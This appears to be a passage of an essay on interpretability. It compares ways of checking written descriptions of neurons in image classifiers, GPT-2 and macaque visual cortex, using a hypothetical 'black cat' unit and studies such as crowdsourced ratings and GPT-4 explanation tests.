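| Description | Images it fits | Share of the exciting images it fits | Share of fitting images that excite the unit | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 2,000 | 100% | 1% | 0.09 |
| Cat | 100 | 100% | 20% | 0.45 |
| Black cat | 20 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
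| Black kitten | 5 | 25% | 100% | 0.50 |

The correlation compares the unit's responses with a list that has a 1 for each image the description fits and a 0 for the rest. For "cat", the responses average 0.002, the list averages 0.01, and the product of the two values for each image averages 0.002. The covariance is 0.002 - 0.002 x 0.01 = 0.00198. Dividing it by both standard deviations, 0.0447 and 0.0995, gives a correlation of 0.45.

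Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, call the third column recall and the fourth precision, although Zhou and colleagues used "precision" for the third column in their study of scene networks. A description can be too broad and still have high recall, or too narrow and still have high precision. When crowd workers judge whether a label fits a unit's top images, as they did for Network Dissection, they measure only recall.

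The researchers tested 18 measures by corrupting correct descriptions. They removed half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the description too narrow, or added wrong labels, which makes it too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for a measure to be reliable, as with the sanity checks for saliency maps that inspired these tests.

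One of the measures that failed, the AUC, is the chance that a description fits an image that excites the unit and not one that doesn't, with ties counting half. For the black-cat unit, it is 0.996 for "cat" and 0.90 for "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues note that experiments in which people chose between two photographs measure roughly the same thing. Someone who mistook the black-cat unit for a cat unit would therefore choose almost perfectly if the other photograph were random, so picture experiments share the AUC's weakness.

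The scoring that Bills and colleagues used for GPT-2 also fails, because it mixes top examples with a few random ones. If we test the black-cat unit on five black cats and five random images that don't activate it, the random images contain no cat in 96% of tests, and the label "cat" then gets a perfect correlation. Even "animal" gets a perfect correlation in a third of tests.

Top images can also make a description too narrow. Suppose another unit gives 10 for black cats, 6 for all other cats and 0 for everything else. Its top 15 images again show only black cats, but the unit's correlation is 0.64 with "black cat" and 0.97 with "cat". Both units would have the same top 15 images, so those images can't show that the units need different descriptions.

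### Scoring descriptions on all images

To compute a correlation, someone has to decide whether the description fits each image. Having three people rate each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs costs about $600 per description. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues found a way to estimate the correlation from far fewer ratings. Unless otherwise stated, the figures below come from their later, larger version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026).

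A random sample doesn't work because most concepts are rare. If we draw 180 of the 10,000 images at random, there is a 70% chance that none shows a black cat. The researchers therefore choose images in proportion to how much each is likely to contribute to the correlation. To estimate this, they use the unit's responses, which they already know, and make a quick guess about whether the description fits using SigLIP, the relative of CLIP from the previous section.

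This oversamples the images that excite the unit, so each image gets a weight that corrects for it. Suppose half of all draws fall on the 20 black cats. Each of these draws then gets a weight of 0.004, and every other draw gets one of about 2. The weighted share of black cats is 0.5 x 0.004 = 0.2%, the same as in the whole collection. Sampling this way reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. The first version of the paper put the factor at 30.

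Careless raters can make a correct description score badly. Workers on Mechanical Turk gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time in a test with known labels. At that rate, they would recognise about 15 of the 20 black cats but also mark about 2,300 other images as black cats. The correct description of the unit would then have a correlation of 0.06 instead of 1.

The remedy is to turn the ratings into a probability with Bayes' rule. If a description fits 5% of images and two of three raters say it fits a particular image, the probability that they are right is only 15%. If all three say so, it is 66%. A majority vote would treat both cases as certain. The researchers also tried starting from SigLIP's estimate for each image instead of a fixed 5%. Together, the sampling and the new way of combining ratings cut the study's cost by a factor of about 40, to $2.16 per description.

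They tested 100 random units from a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet. Three workers rated 180 images for each description. Five methods took part, chosen because they had done best in an automatic comparison. Four of them appeared in the previous section. The fifth, INVERT, picks class names by their AUC. Linear Explanations, the method that describes a unit as a weighted sum, could use only one concept here, so that its descriptions were as simple as the others. The table gives the average correlations, and the last column the approximate time for all 2,048 units of the ResNet layer:

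| Method | ResNet-50, ratings only | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | Transformer, ratings only | Transformer, with SigLIP | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 | 1 hour |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 | 5 minutes |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 | 1 hour |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 255 hours |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 | 55 hours |

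Linear Explanations came first in every column, ahead of the two methods that use large language models. Its average with SigLIP was 0.213, compared with 0.113 for MAIA and 0.104 for Describe-and-Dissect. Linear Explanations also came first in the smaller first study, with 90 images and two raters per description, and CLIP-Dissect came second.

The size of Linear Explanations' lead depends on whether SigLIP's estimates are combined with the ratings. On the transformer, it leads CLIP-Dissect by 0.088 with SigLIP and 0.008 without it. With ratings alone, its lead over CLIP-Dissect isn't statistically significant for either network, but its lead over the other three methods is. Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to choose its descriptions. If SigLIP gives a 90% probability that a description fits and two of three raters disagree, the combined estimate is still 73%, so a mistake that SigLIP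 makes both in choosing a description and in scoring it could count in the method's favour.

*Beyond Top Activations* partly justifies its use of SigLIP with a test on known labels, in which SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per description. The main study had only 540. But the test used clear ImageNet classes, on which SigLIP probably does better than on textures or parts. A separate test without raters used the descriptions to find units that recognise classes from other datasets. On photographs of scenes, Linear Explanations beat CLIP-Dissect only narrowly in that test (0.727 to 0.726). It seems safe to conclude that the language-model methods did not beat the simpler ones, but it is less certain which simple method is best. Largely the same group produced the paper and developed Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect, so its own methods were among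 both the winners and the losers.

The researchers think the language-model methods lost because they use only the strongest responses, as with the second cat unit, and because their quality varies. MAIA wrote the best description for one ResNet unit, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but returned "Undetermined Selectivity" for others. Those runs used GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. A newer model would probably fail less often, but it would still describe the units too narrowly if it was given only their top images.

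The low scores of all five methods matter more than their ranking. The scores are low partly because of the raters and partly because of the units themselves. One ResNet unit responds to both trains and invertebrates, which no single concept can cover. Several units in the transformer were much easier to explain, with correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats. In the automatic comparison, using more concepts also helped, raising the average for Linear Explanations on the ResNet from 0.24 with one concept to 0.38 with between four and five.

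### Testing GPT-4's descriptions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* evaluated GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL and also tested whether the neurons affect that model's output. It used 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations GPT-4 had scored at 0.8 or higher.

In the first test, the researchers only observed the neurons. GPT-3.5 wrote 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the explanation. On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the phrases that fit its explanation, and the explanation fit 50% of the passages that activated the neuron. A neuron for "days of the week" responded to a sentence with "Wednesday" but not to one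 with "Thursday".

These error rates are high for explanations that had seemed among the best. The researchers attribute the difference to the original scoring, which used only a few random excerpts, whereas they tested examples chosen to fit the explanation. The equivalent for the black-cat unit is to look for pictures of cats, most of which are not black, instead of relying on a cat to appear in a random sample.

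The second test copies neuron values from one run of the model into another. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. The researchers store a neuron's value from this run and insert it while the model processes "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. The researchers used similar tasks for units of measurement, verb tenses and capital cities, and swapped the values of larger and larger groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned the relevant concept.

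In most tasks, changing neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations altered the answer about as often as changing random neurons. Neurons chosen for numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons the researchers chose by how well their responses matched the relevant words. In the first layer, the best-matching 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. So the layer contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but choosing neurons by explanation missed them. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

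This is strong evidence against using the explanations to decide which neurons to edit. It doesn't transfer directly to image classifiers, where removing one unit for beds or waterfalls sharply reduced accuracy on particular scenes. A neuron labelled "numbers" may also do something with numbers that the two tasks didn't require, so a failure on a few tasks is weaker evidence than a success would be.

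The researchers also object to writing explanations in ordinary language. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the vague phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks. They suggest a stricter notation, such as a programming language. That would work for "four-digit numbers", but it seems less useful for images, because nobody can write a short program that recognises a cat.

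Later scoring methods fixed part of the problem. For its detection test, EleutherAI takes examples from the whole range of a feature's responses, plus twenty random ones that don't activate it. This would show that "cat" fits better than "black cat" for the unit that responds to all cats. For the original black-cat unit, however, there is an 85% chance that twenty random images contain no cat of another colour, so "cat" would usually still pass. Catching that mistake requires choosing or generating near misses, such as cats of other colours.

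### From a monkey's neurons to words and back to pictures

*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, May 2026) tested descriptions by turning them back into pictures. The study covered 438 neurons from V1, the first visual area of the macaque's cortex, and 205 from V4, an intermediate area. To test far more pictures than an animal can look at, the researchers used digital twins, which are artificial networks trained on real recordings to predict each neuron's response.

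They ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the digital twins and took the 15 that excited each neuron most. For neurons with enough background activity to be suppressed, they also took the 15 with the weakest responses. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a model from Google, wrote a detailed caption for each photograph and then condensed each set of captions into a short description. One V4 neuron, for example, responded to glossy, eye-like shapes. An image generator drew new pictures from the description, and the researchers shifted, rotated and rescaled these to suit the neuron. The table gives the share of neurons for which the best picture reached the goal, compared with random photographs that had gone through the same adjustments:

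| Goal, compared with responses to natural photographs | From descriptions | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, above the 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The comparison with random photographs shows that the descriptions contained information about the neurons. But the digital twins predicted all the responses, and the researchers did not show the new pictures to a monkey. Lad and colleagues also acknowledge that the 95th percentile is a much lower threshold than the one set by the 15 strongest photographs out of 1.2 million.

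Counting only the best picture makes the test even easier for a broad description to pass. If someone described the black-cat unit as "cat" and a generator drew ten cats, each with a 20% chance of being black, at least one would be black 89% of the time, so "cat" would usually pass. This also explains how 96% of neurons can pass in the macaque study while the descriptions in the crowdsourced study reach correlations of only about 0.2. The macaque study tests whether a description can lead to one strongly exciting picture, whereas the crowdsourced study tests whether it predicts the response to every picture.

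Lad and colleagues also measured how much information the descriptions lost. For each pair of V4 neurons, they computed how similar the neurons' responses were, and then how similar the photographs that activated them most, or their descriptions, were. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.52 for the photographs, 0.36 for the descriptions and 0.43 for pictures generated from the descriptions. The generator received only text, so it can't have restored information about a neuron that was missing from the text. Some of the drop from 0.52 to 0.36 probably came from the way a computer compares texts, which turning them into pictures avoided. The neurons' predicted responses to the new pictures correlated at 0.49 with the original similarities in V4, but only 0.25 in V1. V1 neurons respond to edges at exact angles and scales, which people have few words to describe.

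### Point by point

Pictures can show a texture, an exact curve or the cross between an ottoman and a goat that the network with the original cat unit responded to. *AutoPsych*, a proposal for automating perception experiments, points out that tests relying on language models are limited to concepts that can be put into text. Words are better for stating conditions and exclusions. "Black cats, but no other cats" is short and clear, while a row of black cats doesn't show that the unit ignores white ones.

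Viewers have to interpret pictures themselves, and they differ in how they do it. When a model describes the pictures, it has already interpreted them, and the reader can't see what it missed. The reader then has to interpret the description too. In the crowdsourced study, agreement between raters on whether a description fit an image was only 0.27 for ResNet units and 0.19 for the transformer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some raters were careless, but some descriptions were also vague.

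A top-activating photograph shows only that it excited the unit. A viewer may wrongly conclude that the unit responds to cats, but has usually not written that conclusion down. A written description predicts how the unit will respond to every image, so a few white cats that leave the unit at 0 are enough to refute "cat". This seems to be the best argument for words, provided that somebody looks for such counterexamples.

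Finding the top-activating photographs takes very little computation, since one pass through the collection yields them for every unit, and most describing programs need them anyway. CLIP-Dissect adds about 0.15 seconds per unit. MAIA adds about seven and a half minutes, plus $0.65 to $1.16 in fees in the crowdsourced study. Paying people costs more. The ratings needed to check one description cost $2.16, and the estimate of $25,000 for testing people on the pictures of 7,000 Inception units comes to about $3.60 per unit. Words are much faster to look through than pictures, because a person can search 2,048 short descriptions for "face" in a second but would need hours to view as many sets of photographs.

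Neither the pictures nor the words describe a unit's effect on the output. If the later layers multiplied the black-cat unit's response by zero, the photographs would look the same and "black cat" would still have a correlation of 1, but removing the unit would not change the output. *Beyond Top Activations* mentions newer explanations that describe what a unit does to the output, and notes that testing these will require different methods.

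None of these studies establishes whether pictures or descriptions help people more. The picture experiments included no descriptions, and raters in the crowdsourced study judged whether a description fit an image but did not predict how the unit would respond. A direct test would give one group a unit's photographs, a second group its description and a third group both, then ask all three to predict the unit's responses to new images, including near misses such as white cats and black dogs.

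Until somebody runs such a test, pictures seem most useful for studying a few units closely, especially in early layers, where few words describe what the units respond to, while words seem most useful for searching thousands of units for those that might respond to faces or written text. Using both takes little more work than using words alone. For the black-cat unit, a program might propose "cat" from the top photographs, and a person would notice that every cat in them is black. Testing the unit on pictures of white cats and black dogs would then show which part of the description matters, and setting the unit to zero would show whether the classifier uses it.
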